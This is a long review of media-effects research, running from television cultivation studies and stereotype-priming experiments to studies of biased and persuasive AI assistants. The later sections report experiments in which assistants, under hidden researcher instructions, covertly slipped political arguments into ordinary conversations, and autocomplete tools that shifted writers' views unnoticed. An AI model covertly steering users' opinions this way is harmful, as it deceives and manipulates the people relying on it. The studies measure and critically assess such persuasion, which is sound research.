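People who watch a lot of television differ from other people in age, income, education and other ways. In 1980 and 1981 the sociologist Paul Hirsch reanalysed the national surveys that Gerbner's team had used. When he controlled for several of these characteristics at once, the relationship between viewing and beliefs largely disappeared. He also found that people who never watched television were often more fearful or mistrustful than light viewers, which is the opposite of what would happen if viewing steadily increased fear and mistrust.

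Gerbner's team answered that an average near zero can conceal effects in particular groups. Controlling for eight characteristics at once, they found a correlation of 0.14 between viewing and feelings of alienation among people with some college education, compared with 0.01 among high-school graduates and −0.03 among people with less schooling. This is a fair reply to the claim that television affects nobody, but weaker support for the theory, because mainstreaming was a recent refinement and the college group contained only about 240 people. The evidence on fear was stronger. The correlation between viewing and fearful answers in the 1979 survey fell from 0.16 to 0.10 after controls, so the measured characteristics explained more than a third of it.

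In Toronto, Doob and Macdonald (1979) found that television viewing no longer predicted fear once they controlled for neighbourhood crime. People in dangerous areas may have good reason both to be afraid and to stay in and watch television. Gerbner and colleagues interpreted the results as resonance, because the link between viewing and fear was strongest in high-crime areas. When they tried to confirm this in their own survey, they had no neighbourhood crime figures and used income as a substitute.

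Fear could also lead people to watch more television. To test this, Gerbner and colleagues followed 349 schoolchildren in New Jersey. Those who watched more television in one year were more fearful and mistrustful the next, even after the researchers accounted for their earlier answers, IQ and family background. But fear also seemed to lead children to watch more later. The researchers pointed out that both can be true, and such two-way influence is normal in later reinforcing-spirals models.

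If television's message causes the cultivation effect, countries with different television should show different results. Some do, such as Britain, where programmes contained little violence and the chapter in Bryant and Zillmann reports little support for cultivated fear. Other findings are harder to explain. Dutch television resembled American television in many ways, yet the links between viewing and fear there were weak. Australian students who watched more American programmes saw Australia as more dangerous, but not the United States.

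W. James Potter's *Cultivation Theory and Research* (1994) criticised the field's methods, and his *A Critical Analysis of Cultivation Theory* (2014) questioned how far the research had tested Gerbner's theory. He argued that many studies measured something narrower than exposure to a whole system of messages, and the relationships they found remained weak. In a later article, he showed that "cultivation" means different things in Gerbner's theory, in his project's design and in the studies that followed.

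The 2021 meta-analysis partly answers this. Total viewing predicted beliefs that match television's portrayal of the world better than viewing particular genres did, as Gerbner's theory implies. However, the correlation between total viewing and those beliefs weakened over time, and evidence of causation has to come from other kinds of study.

### A town before and after television

One such study examined a Canadian town that still had no television in 1973 because of poor signal reception, rather than any objection to television. Tannis MacBeth Williams and her colleagues at the University of British Columbia called the town Notel and studied it just before television arrived and again two years later. They compared it with two similar towns: Unitel, which received a Canadian public channel, and Multitel, which also received the three big American networks. Williams's report in Steinbring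 and Granzberg (1980), *Telecommunications in Transcultural Perspective*, gives the median viewing time before the change as 0 hours a week in Notel, 21 in Unitel and 23 in Multitel. Two years later it was 25 hours in all three.

The results closest to the example of nurses and engineers come from 438 pupils in the sixth and ninth grades, who rated how well various behaviours suited boys and girls of their own age. Before television, boys in Notel held less traditional views than boys in the other towns, but two years later the boys' views no longer differed between towns. Girls in Notel started out less traditional than girls in Multitel and ended up more traditional than girls in both other towns. Pupils' descriptions of what their own mothers and fathers did showed no such change, perhaps because pupils could see that for themselves.

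Researchers also watched younger children in the playground and recorded acts of physical and verbal aggression. Both increased in Notel. The team observed 45 children across the three towns both times, and Centerwall (1993), in *Television and Violent Crime*, reports that physical aggression rose by 160% in Notel and did not change in the comparison towns. Centerwall also describes a study of two Indian communities in northern Manitoba that got television four years apart. Boys in each community became more aggressive after television arrived there, which makes a region-wide change a less likely cause.

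Several other measures, including vocabulary, spatial ability and creativity with drawings, showed no effect in Notel. Verbal creativity fell. Reading scores fell among boys in second grade and among both sexes in third grade, but children who had already learned to read well did not get worse.

Notel is better evidence of causation than a survey because having television there did not depend on whether a family was already fearful or traditional. But only one town gained television, so anything else that happened there in those two years could have contributed to the changes. The questionnaires on sex roles were anonymous, so the researchers could not follow individual pupils. And 25 hours of television a week replaces other activities, so an effect need not come from what the programmes showed. Williams thought that lost play experience best explained the fall in verbal creativity.

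The study also provides some evidence against the idea that harm accumulates over long exposure. Children in Multitel had been watching for longer, and their channels showed more violence, yet after two years the children in Notel were more aggressive. Williams suggested that exposure beyond a certain threshold adds little to television's effect. Television's novelty may also have made Notel's children respond more strongly at first, in which case a later visit might have found a smaller effect.

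In rural India, cable television had the opposite effect on attitudes to gender. *The Power of TV* followed individuals for three years and found that after cable arrived, women reported more autonomy, and people became less accepting of wife-beating and less inclined to prefer sons. In both places, television may have moved views towards its own portrayal of women, which was more traditional than existing views in Notel but less traditional than those in rural India. The Indian findings also show that cultivation can benefit people.

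### What carries over to chatbots

Cultivation theory assumes that everyone receives the same message, repeated constantly and largely unchosen. Gerbner and colleagues argued in 2002 that viewers choose when to watch more than what to watch, and that heavy viewers can't avoid patterns that recur in every kind of programme. Chatbot users, by contrast, choose what they ask, and each receives different text.

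Differently worded responses can still share a slant, as did the worker profiles that van der Linden and colleagues collected from separate requests. Someone who asks for a story about an engineer has chosen the topic, but usually not the engineer's sex. That detail can be as common and unchosen as anything on television, though a user may encounter it far less often.

Other slants depend on the user. An assistant that tends to agree could reinforce one person's trust in others and another person's suspicion of them. Their views would then diverge, the reverse of mainstreaming, while the average belief stayed the same. The cultivation differential could be zero even though both people had changed. To detect the change, researchers would have to measure each person's views at the start.

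Hours of use are also a poor measure of a chatbot user's exposure. For television, Bilandzic and Rössler (2004), in *Life according to television*, found that crime dramas, soap operas and talk shows had different effects, some of which did not fit the basic theory. For social media, Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan found higher correlations for specific types of content than for general use, and lower ones when studies measured active use. Chatbot use is active, so the content a chatbot delivers to a user should be a better measure of exposure than hours. Gerbner's team could tape a week of drama and know what was available to the whole country, but researchers studying chatbots would need users' private conversations.

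Causation is easier to establish for chatbots than for television. Gerbner and colleagues complained that they could not find people who had never been exposed to television but resembled viewers in every other important way. Chatbot researchers can randomly assign people a slanted or a neutral version of the same assistant, much as experiments on stereotyped news assign people different stories.

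The television findings also give a rough idea of how large an effect to expect from an assistant. Television greatly exaggerated violence, and American adults in the late 1970s watched it for about three hours a day. Yet the correlation between viewing and beliefs is only about 0.1, and television probably doesn't cause all of it. An assistant that mentions male nurses slightly too rarely distorts reality much less, and people spend much less of the day using it. Its effect on beliefs about nurses is therefore likely to be well below 0.1, unless an answer influences people far more than a scene in a drama does. It might, since users ask for answers and often treat them as information. But if Shrum is right, television viewers also forget to discount what they have seen, so knowing that drama is fiction may protect them less than they think.

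## How mild repetition teaches stereotypes

Even if television causes the differences in belief that cultivation researchers found, their surveys can't show how a particular scene or sentence changes the person who encounters it. Psychologists distinguish between associative learning, in which things encountered together become linked in memory, and propositional learning, in which a person considers a claim and accepts or rejects it. A mild slant could strengthen an association even if it contains no claim worth rejecting.

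### Association and proposition

In *Effects of Long-Term Exposure to News Stereotypes on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes*, Arendt and Northup (2015) explain both processes using local television news in the United States, which over-represents Black people as criminals. Each such story makes a viewer think of "Black" and "criminal" at the same moment, which strengthens the link between the two ideas. The viewer doesn't have to agree that they are connected. Later, meeting a Black person may bring crime to mind, even for someone who considers the connection unjust.

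When an interviewer asks for an opinion, the viewer turns the gut reaction into a statement, such as "I don't like this group", and compares it with other beliefs, including the belief that prejudice is wrong. If the statement conflicts with those beliefs, the viewer can reject it and give a kinder answer. Psychologists call the automatic link an implicit stereotype and the stated belief an explicit one.

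Questionnaires measure explicit stereotypes. Researchers often measure implicit ones with the Implicit Association Test (IAT), in which people sort words as fast as they can by pressing one of two keys. In one round, foreign names share a key with crime words, and in another with harmless words. Someone who sorts faster when foreign names and crime words share a key gets a positive score. The score is roughly the difference in speed between the two rounds divided by the standard deviation of that person's response times.

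"The nurse checked her watch" presents a nurse and a woman together without making a general claim that a reader could reject as false or sexist, as they could with "Nursing is women's work." Arendt, Marquart and Matthes (2015) similarly argue in *Effects of Right-Wing Populist Political Advertising on Implicit and Explicit Stereotypes* that people recognise bias more easily in a poster's slogan than in a newspaper article. They also cite evidence that rejecting a message weakens its automatic effect mainly if people do it while reading. To weaken the effect, a chatbot user would therefore have to object to each slanted pronoun as it appeared, which hardly anyone would do.

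But an accurate assistant would also portray about 87 of every 100 nurses as women, compared with 95 for the slanted one, so any effect of the slant has to come from the extra eight.

Whether a group brings a stereotype to mind may also depend on the situation. *Automatic Activation of Age Stereotypes* describes repeated failures to show that the category "old" activates stereotypes by itself. People responded faster to the word "slow" after reading about an old person crossing the street, but not after reading about one watering flowers. A link between nurses and women might likewise affect someone's thinking only in some situations.

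### What children learn from generic sentences

"Girls like pink" makes a claim that is unusually hard to refute because it is a generic, a sentence about a whole category that doesn't specify how many of its members it covers. *Linguistic stereotyping in natural language* explains that one boy who doesn't play with trucks disproves "All boys play with trucks" but not "Boys play with trucks". For the same reason, a reviewer might well accept "Girls like pink" in a bedtime story.

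In 2012, Marjorie Rhodes, Sarah-Jane Leslie and Christina Tworek tested what people learn from such sentences. They showed four-year-olds and adults pictures of Zarpies, an imaginary social group that didn't correspond to any familiar one, as *What a Loaded Generalization* (2015) explains. Some participants heard generics, such as "Zarpies are scared of ladybugs", while others heard sentences about individuals, such as "This Zarpie is scared of ladybugs".

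Children and adults who heard generics were more likely to see Zarpies as a distinct kind of people whose traits come from their nature, a belief psychologists call essentialism. In another study, the researchers led some parents to hold essentialist beliefs about Zarpies. Those parents then used more generics when talking to their children about Zarpies, so the belief can spread through ordinary conversation.

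Later work complicates this result. *There is no privileged link between kinds and essences early in development* (Noyes and Keil, 2020), a preregistered study of 240 American children aged 4 to 9, found that generics always led children to think a trait was not accidental. But the four- and five-year-olds attributed the trait to upbringing rather than inner nature. Older children chose between these explanations depending on whether the traits were biological or cultural. A child who hears that girls like pink may therefore conclude only that people teach girls to like it.

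Essentialist beliefs can affect how children feel about other groups. In *Essentialism promotes children's inter-ethnic bias*, Diesendruck and Menahem (2015) read stories to 48 Jewish Israeli six-year-olds. Those who heard a story that treated ethnicity as part of a person's nature drew a Jewish and an Arab character farther apart than the other children did. The sample was small, and the story was more direct than most acceptable chatbot answers would be.

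Rebecca Bigler and Lynn Liben's developmental intergroup theory gives a broader account of how children form stereotypes. According to the summary in *Ageist attitudes are already evident in pre‐ and early‐school children*, children first sort people by noticeable features, such as appearance. They then form attitudes toward these groups by combining their own experience with how other people talk about the groups and the traits those people assign to them.

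Group labels alone can bias children. In a 1997 experiment by Bigler and two colleagues, children at a summer school wore blue or yellow T-shirts for several weeks. They came to favour their own colour when teachers used the colours to organise the class, but not when teachers ignored them. An assistant that constantly mentions whether someone is a boy or a girl could similarly encourage children to sort people by sex, even if it never assigns either group a trait.

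The Zarpies experiments show that a few sentences can teach a child something about a group. Because they varied the kind of sentence rather than the number, they didn't test whether hearing more sentences teaches a child more.

### Experiments that vary the number of exposures

In *Toward a Dose-Response Account of Media Priming*, communication researcher Florian Arendt assigned 351 people to nine conditions that differed in how often they encountered stereotyped newspaper content, and then measured their estimates of social reality. He uses "dose" to mean the number of exposures, not the strength of the slant in each one. The results followed a bell curve. The effect appeared only above a threshold, rose to a peak and declined at very high frequencies.

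Arendt suggested that such a threshold could help define an acceptable daily intake of harmful media content. But a daily limit also depends on how much of the previous day's effect remains, which an experiment on immediate effects can't measure. A threshold could also count for or against the cumulative-exposure model, depending on how long effects last. If people retain earlier exposures, ten slanted answers might together cross a threshold that none reaches alone, but if each exposure fades before the next, rare slanted answers might never cross it.

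*Dose-Dependent Media Priming Effects of Stereotypic Newspaper Articles* (2013) reports an experiment that measured both explicit and implicit stereotypes. As the dose of stereotypic articles increased, the effect on explicit stereotypes rose and then fell, while the effect on implicit stereotypes followed a curve with no such decline. One plausible explanation is that readers who encounter many stereotypes notice the pattern and correct their stated opinions, but can't so easily correct the reaction times used to measure implicit stereotypes. If so, the effect on explicit stereotypes might not decline when users never notice the slant.

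Arendt and colleagues then tested much more blatant messages on 186 students at an Austrian university. Each student saw 12 political posters, each for ten seconds. Zero, two, four or six of the posters showed a photograph of a male criminal with a foreign name, a label such as "burglar" or "drug dealer", and the slogan "Drop criminal foreigners". The students then took an IAT on foreigners and crime and estimated what share of criminal suspects and convicted offenders were foreigners.

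The average IAT score was 0.52 for students who saw no stereotyped posters, 0.67 for those who saw two, 0.66 for four and 0.65 for six. Seeing two posters raised implicit stereotypes by nearly half a standard deviation, and seeing more had no further effect. Arendt and colleagues had predicted this plateau, reasoning that a message either reactivates a stereotype people already know or doesn't, much as a nerve cell either fires or doesn't.

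The plateau is evidence against accumulation, but the estimate is imprecise. The difference between six posters and two was −0.02, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.16 to 0.12, so the four extra posters could have added almost as much as the first two did. The comparison between six posters and none also contains a reporting error. The paper gives a p-value of 0.02, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur 2% of the time if the posters had no effect, but the test statistic in the same sentence corresponds to a p-value of about 0.07.

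Most of the students, who leaned politically left, said they had mentally rejected the posters. Their average agreement with statements such as "I thought 'NO!'" was 4.1 out of 5. But Arendt and colleagues estimated that this rejection lowered IAT scores by only 0.02 to 0.035, compared with a total rise of about 0.15. They didn't assign students to reject or accept the posters, so the estimate could partly reflect other differences between the students.

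The posters had no statistically significant effect on explicit stereotypes, but the experiment could have missed a substantial one. Students who saw four posters gave estimates 0.60 points higher on a ten-point scale than students who saw none, with an interval from −0.01 to 1.23 (about 0.7 SD at the upper end). The results are therefore stronger evidence that the posters had an immediate effect on implicit stereotypes than that they had no effect on explicit ones.

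### Years of news and single articles

To study longer exposure, Arendt and Northup surveyed people about their news habits and gave them an IAT. Among 316 American students, those who watched more local television news had more negative implicit attitudes towards Black people. Each extra hour of viewing per day was associated with a 0.144-point higher IAT score, a result that was barely significant (p = 0.048). News viewing had no detectable total effect on explicit attitudes.

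That difference is about as large as the one that two posters produced within minutes. The two IATs measured different associations, so the comparison is rough. But if each news story added as much as a poster and the effects lasted, heavy viewers should differ from light viewers much more than they do.

The association didn't replicate in a study of 489 Austrian students and a tabloid that over-represents foreigners as criminals. Students who read the tabloid on more days did not have more negative implicit attitudes towards foreigners. Arendt and Northup then suggested that many readers might skip the crime stories, and tested this on 470 new participants. More frequent reading predicted negative implicit attitudes only among people who usually read the tabloid's crime articles.

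The third survey is a fair test of the explanation because Arendt and Northup proposed the explanation before collecting that survey's data. But none of the surveys can show whether crime stories made readers more negative or negative readers chose more crime stories. The researchers also excluded members of the stereotyped groups, so the surveys don't show how these stories affect them.

Müller, Ludwig and Freudenthaler (2026), in *Priming Effects of Emotion-Based Group Stigmatization in the News*, come closer to testing a mild slant. They randomly assigned 2,139 people in Germany to read one of 638 real news articles that mentioned either Turks or Greeks, often only in passing. A computer scored each article by how close the group's name was to words suggesting fear, such as "crime" and "risk", or admiration, such as "successful". A word's weight in the score halved with every 23 words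 between it and the group's name.

Readers rated a group's traits slightly more favourably if the article they read associated the group more with admiration. A one-unit difference in the slant score changed their ratings by 0.67 points on a scale from 1 to 101, or about 0.03 SD. Müller and colleagues call the effect nontrivial, although they had set 0.1 SD as the smallest effect of interest. They found no detectable change in implicit evaluations, general feelings towards the group, fear of it or willingness to approach its members.

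This is the reverse of the pattern for the posters, which changed implicit stereotypes but had no detectable effect on explicit ones. It counts against the idea that mild slants work mainly through association. The null result for implicit evaluations is also fairly precise, since the interval excludes effects larger than about 0.05 SD per unit of slant. Müller and colleagues suggest that implicit attitudes may change only with repeated exposure or more obvious cues. That would fit the cumulative-exposure model, but the study didn't test repeated exposure, since each participant read only one article.

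### What implicit measures predict

A change in an IAT score matters only if it affects what people do. Arendt and Northup argue that implicit attitudes often predict spontaneous behaviour, such as how someone acts towards a stranger, better than questionnaires do. Questionnaires mainly predict behaviour that people control. The two kinds of measure correlate only weakly (0.24 on average in a meta-analysis of 126 studies), so one could contain information the other lacks.

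Other psychologists doubt that the IAT adds much. In a 2013 meta-analysis, Frederick Oswald and colleagues found that it predicted discrimination no better than simple questionnaires did. In 2019, Patrick Forscher and colleagues pooled 492 studies that tried to change people's scores on implicit measures. The scores often changed a little, but those changes did not explain changes in behaviour. Müller and colleagues acknowledge the dispute over what the IAT measures, and treat their own IAT results as only one indication of how readers responded.

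Forscher and colleagues' findings are the most relevant to chatbots, because the cumulative-exposure model is about change. An IAT score could predict behaviour only because both reflect a person's upbringing, in which case changing the score would not change the behaviour. A parent's offhand remark to a daughter about engineering is the kind of spontaneous behaviour that implicit stereotypes should influence, if they influence any. Researchers who want to know whether a slanted assistant does harm should therefore record the advice parents give as well as their reaction times.

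### Experiments with biased AI

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) provides the strongest evidence that people learn an AI system's bias through repetition. Its experiments involved 1,401 people in total. In the first, participants saw each set of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad.

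An initial group of 50 people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. Glickman and Sharot then trained an image-recognition system on these answers, and it answered "more sad" 65% of the time. Training amplified the slight human bias because the human answers were inconsistent, so the system could improve its predictions by favouring the more common answer.

Another 50 people then made 300 judgements with this system. Each time, they gave their own answer, saw the system's answer and could change theirs. Their initial answers matter most because they gave them before seeing the system's answer about those faces. These initial answers were "more sad" 50.7% of the time in the first block of 50 judgements and 61.4% in the last.

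The bias accumulated within a session. Participants had learned to judge new faces as the system did, rather than copying its answer to the set in front of them. When the answers came from other people instead, participants' bias didn't grow. Part of the difference came from whether the answers were labeled as an AI's or a person's. Participants who believed the AI was a person ended at 55.3%, and those who believed human answers came from an AI ended at 54.6%.

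In another experiment, participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. One algorithm overestimated this by about 25 points on average. In a follow-up with 50 people and five blocks of trials, participants' own estimates became about 5 points too high on average, and the error grew by roughly a point per block. In the main experiment, an accurate algorithm made people more accurate. Participants thought it had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two had influenced them equally.

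The experiment most relevant to stereotypes about nurses and engineers used Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When Glickman and Sharot asked it for photographs of a financial manager, 85% of the images showed White men, while 44.3% of financial managers in the United States are men of any race. In the experiment, 100 participants repeatedly chose which of six people, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, was most likely to be a financial manager.

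Before seeing the generated images, participants chose the White man 32.4% of the time. They then viewed sets of three images for 1.5 seconds each, and afterwards chose him 38.2% of the time. In a control group that viewed abstract patterns, the share fell from 28.4% to 27.3%. The images contained no explicit claim about who becomes a financial manager, so participants may have learned by association. They may also have made a deliberate inference, since they knew the images were supposed to show financial managers and could have treated them as evidence.

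In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025) report four experiments with 782 participants, who looked at photographs of strangers and chose traits that matched their first impressions. Earlier raters had scored each trait by how strongly they associated it with men or women. Participants judged 24 faces without advice and another 24 with advice they believed came from an AI. Some of the advice reinforced gender stereotypes and some reversed them.

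Participants chose stereotyped traits even without advice. Stereotyped advice increased this bias, and counter-stereotyped advice reversed it. The table gives the bias in participants' choices as a share of the bias in the advice, for the strongest version of each kind.

| Experiment | Participants | Form of advice | Stereotyped advice | Counter-stereotyped advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 203 | Highlighted traits | 37% | 21% |
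| 2 | 191 | Highlighted traits | 46% | 29% |
| 3 | 192 | GPT-3.5 descriptions told to repeat set traits | 51% | 45% |
| 4 | 196 | GPT-3.5 descriptions with freer wording | 51% | 40% |

Allan and colleagues conclude that advice is more persuasive when it agrees with a stereotype, although the difference was not statistically significant in the last two experiments. Part of the gap may come from measuring how often participants follow the advice, because their existing bias raises that percentage for stereotyped advice and lowers it for counter-stereotyped advice, even if both kinds shift choices equally. However, participants followed counter-stereotyped advice about women as often as stereotyped advice, and followed it less often only when it concerned men.

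The reversal suggests that a slant against the stereotype, like Gemini's towards female engineers, could weaken a user's stereotypes. Neutral advice had less consistent results, removing participants' bias in the third experiment but not in the fourth.

These results don't show that participants learned anything lasting. The advice stayed on the screen while they chose, and Allan and colleagues didn't test them again without it. Once the advice was gone, participants might have gone back to choosing as they did at the start.

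### From a laboratory session to months of use

Each session in the experiments by Allan and colleagues took about 20 minutes, and the students in the poster experiment spent two minutes looking at posters. Glickman and Sharot measured learning across hundreds of judgements, but say more research is needed to find out whether the bias lasts. None of these experiments shows what people would have believed the next day, let alone after months of ordinary use.

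Exposure in the laboratory is also much more concentrated. A user who saw one relevant answer a day would take about ten months to match the 300 trials in the face experiment. At the earlier estimate of 13 a year, it would take 23 years. In the meantime the user would meet real nurses, watch films and talk to other people, any of which could reinforce the slant or counteract it. Participants judging faces had no comparable source of information about whether the system was right.

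Months of use could also teach people more than a short experiment does. Users may come to trust an assistant that has helped them many times, and Glickman and Sharot expect children to adopt an AI system's biases more readily than adults. But the biases in their experiments were much stronger than the bias of an assistant that makes a few extra nurses female.

The gap between exposures may matter most. In the face experiment, trials were only seconds apart, and participants' bias grew by about 0.04 percentage points per trial. If one exposure a day added the same amount, the bias would level off at 0.08 points when people retained 50% of it from one day to the next, and at 4 points when they retained 99%.

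## How strong a slant is and how often it reaches a user

In a laboratory experiment, researchers decide how biased an AI system is and how many of its answers each participant sees. In ordinary use, the strength of a slant (the dose) depends on the model, and the number of slanted answers a user sees (the delivered exposure) depends mostly on what the user asks about.

If the effect of each answer did not fade, the total change in a user would be the unit effect multiplied by the delivered exposure. A user who received 13 answers a year about nurses and engineers, each with a unit effect of 0.01 SD, would change by 0.13 SD over the year.

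The total effect of slanted answers can be small because each answer has almost no effect or because users see very few of them. The difference matters because the number users see can change quickly. If a company adds a careers feature to its assistant, users might read ten times as many answers about nurses and engineers, even though each answer is no more slanted than before.

### What one accurate summary does

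In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (2026), Shu, Karell and colleagues measured the effect of a single exposure to a slant that nobody had asked for. They gave 1,912 Americans short accounts of the Seattle General Strike of 1919, in which 65,000 workers stopped work for several days, and of student protests in 1968 that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments.

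Some participants read Wikipedia's accounts. Others read summaries by the language model GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to write as a historian and teacher, from a liberal perspective, or from a conservative perspective. All the AI summaries were factually accurate and differed only in framing. After each account, participants gave their opinions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

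| Account | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.14 SD |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | +0.28 SD |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.13 SD |

The default summaries moved opinions half as far as the deliberately liberal ones. Because participants answered questions on each subject right after reading about it, 0.14 SD is roughly the effect of a single answer on opinions about its subject. A fact-checker would have passed every summary, so this is good evidence that an acceptable answer can have a measurable effect.

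The experiment is weaker evidence that the default summaries were slanted. Wikipedia isn't a benchmark in the way workforce statistics are, and the experiment shows only that the two sources left readers with different opinions. The effect of the default summaries was also not statistically significant among liberals, moderates or conservatives taken separately. The groups may have been too small to reveal an effect, but the overall effect of 0.14 could also be less reliable than it appears.

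Daniel Karell, the study's senior author, told Dolan (2026), in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, that the team probably found an effect because few people knew much about these events. Karell would have expected no effect for the September 11 attacks, on which people already hold strong views. If that is right, the unit effect should shrink as a user learns about a subject, and a tenth summary of the Seattle strike would add less than the first. Karell thinks the effects might accumulate over many uses, but the experiment didn't test this.

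### Writing with a biased assistant

An assistant that suggests text while someone writes can deliver many slanted phrases in a few minutes. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant configured to argue for one side. Their posts and their answers to a survey afterwards leaned towards that side.

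Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues extended this work in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (2026). According to Dolan's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (2026), 1,485 people wrote an essay on standardised testing in education. GPT-3.5 suggested phrases to some of them as they typed. The phrases were about 24 words long and favoured testing, and the writers could accept them by pressing a key. Others wrote without help, or read a list of the AI's arguments before starting.

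People who wrote with an AI assistant were nearly half a point closer to its position afterward, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote alone. A list of arguments had a smaller effect, so the effect of each exposure to a text depends on how people encounter it as well as on what it contains.

Attitudes also shifted among the roughly 30% of users who accepted none of the suggestions, which suggests that seeing the phrases is enough. But these users chose to refuse the suggestions, so they may have differed from the people who wrote alone in ways that affected their answers.

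In a second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before writing about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Their attitudes moved towards the assistant's position, but the control group's did not. Telling people about the bias before or after they wrote didn't reduce the shift, a finding that Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, sums up as "nothing helped" in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

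This slant was strong. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* gives the example of a participant who typed "In my view" and had the sentence completed with an argument that the death penalty violates the Eighth Amendment. Yet about three-quarters of the people who had the assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced. Any one completion could pass as a guess at what the writer meant, but the guesses always favored the same side. The experiments fit the cumulative-exposure model well in that respect, but the half-point effect came from a whole writing session rather than one phrase. Dolan notes that the researchers measured only short-term effects, and that nobody yet knows whether repeated use would compound them.

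### How often a subject comes up

To be persuaded, a person must receive a message and then accept it, a distinction political scientists take from John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). When researchers pay people to read a text or talk to a chatbot, they guarantee that those people receive the message.

Chatbots can have large effects on people who discuss politics with them. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, describes an experiment in which more than 42,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 language models, and their views moved about 10 points on a 100-point scale. Simon calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and thinks that getting someone's attention is harder. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates that a chatbot can persuade a voter for $48 to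 $74, compared with $100 for traditional methods, but concludes that chatbots probably don't yet pose a substantial threat to democracy because it is hard to get large numbers of voters to talk to them.

Records of ordinary use support this view. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* found that politics made up about half a percent of American conversations with Anthropic's chatbot in April and May 2026, about the same as home furnishing. Only 3% of those political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. At these rates, someone who has ten conversations a week would discuss politics two or three times a year and get political advice about once in 13 years. Primary elections raised the share of political conversations by about a fifth, but it remained very low.

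These are averages, and a few users may discuss politics every day. Those users would encounter an assistant's political slant often, while most others would hardly encounter it at all.

### An assistant that argued quietly for eight weeks

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) measured how often a slant reached people in everyday use and how much it persuaded them. They built a chatbot service that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 and had the usual features, such as web search, voice and file uploads. They emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled.

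For the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to get used to the service through tasks such as planning trips, checking political claims and looking up economic data. Participants could also bring over their preferences from an assistant they already used. Their average trust in the service rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. This makes the experiment more realistic than one in which people talk to an unfamiliar chatbot once.

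Velez and colleagues then randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups. A covert group of 1,422 got an assistant with a hidden instruction about universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone without conditions. A control group of 1,106 used the same assistant without the instruction. An overt group of 632 used the control group's assistant and, at the end, had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued about UBI. Users in all three groups received $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

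Both kinds of persuasion opposed the participant's view, so the hidden instruction told the assistant to argue for UBI with opponents and against it with supporters. If a conversation touched on jobs, money, taxes, automation, poverty or welfare, the assistant was to mention UBI in passing, at most once per conversation, and add one or two sentences for its side. If no opening arose, it was not to bring up UBI.

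The researchers picked UBI to give covert persuasion a good chance. Politicians rarely discuss it, so few people have fixed opinions on it, and it is relevant to many everyday questions about work and money. On the researchers' service, 1.8% of conversations were about economic problems and another 4.5% were about everyday money and work, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion.

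### How much of the argument arrived

Over the eight weeks, people in the covert group had 92,308 conversations, or about 65 each. The assistant mentioned UBI in about 3.4% of these, a little over two per person, and 40% of the group never saw it mention UBI.

Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone to encounter the subject, but after five weeks only a third of the group had. They therefore added an economics story to the service's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on its home page. They made both changes for all three groups to keep the comparison fair. They estimate that reaching as many people without these changes would have taken another 11 weeks.

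The assistant also did not always argue its assigned side when it mentioned UBI. When it opposed UBI, it often began by acknowledging the policy's benefits. By the researchers' count, only 44% of the covert group had any conversation in which the assistant argued its assigned side, and the average was 1.2 such conversations per person.

The assistant raised UBI much more often in tests before the trial. When the researchers ran the final instruction on 100 first messages from participants' earlier conversations, the assistant raised UBI in 30% of cases when arguing in favour and 23% when arguing against. Those messages came from weeks when participants were doing paid tasks, some of them on economics, which may explain part of the gap. In the trial itself, the assistant had an opportunity to raise UBI in about 18 conversations per person, and did so in about one in nine of them. An evaluator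 who had only the earlier test would have overestimated participants' exposure several times over.

### Covert remarks and one open argument

At the end of the eight weeks, 2,566 people answered three questions about UBI. The covert group's attitudes had moved slightly toward the assistant's position compared with everyone else's. The overt group then had its conversation about UBI, while the other two groups chatted about autumn, and everyone answered the questions again.

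| Measure | Eight weeks of covert remarks | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.00 to 0.07 SD | 0.31 to 0.41 SD |
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Change in a hypothetical vote on $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical length of the sentences naming UBI, per conversation | 54 words | 212 words |

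The covert effect is barely statistically significant. Velez and colleagues used a one-sided test, which looks for change only in the predicted direction, and got a p-value of 0.025. An ordinary two-sided test would give about 0.05. The interval for the effect on the hypothetical vote runs from −1.6 to 3.7 percentage points, so there may have been no effect.

The models could persuade people. In a separate trial with 1,000 people before the launch, one conversation about UBI moved attitudes by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and 0.82 with Claude.

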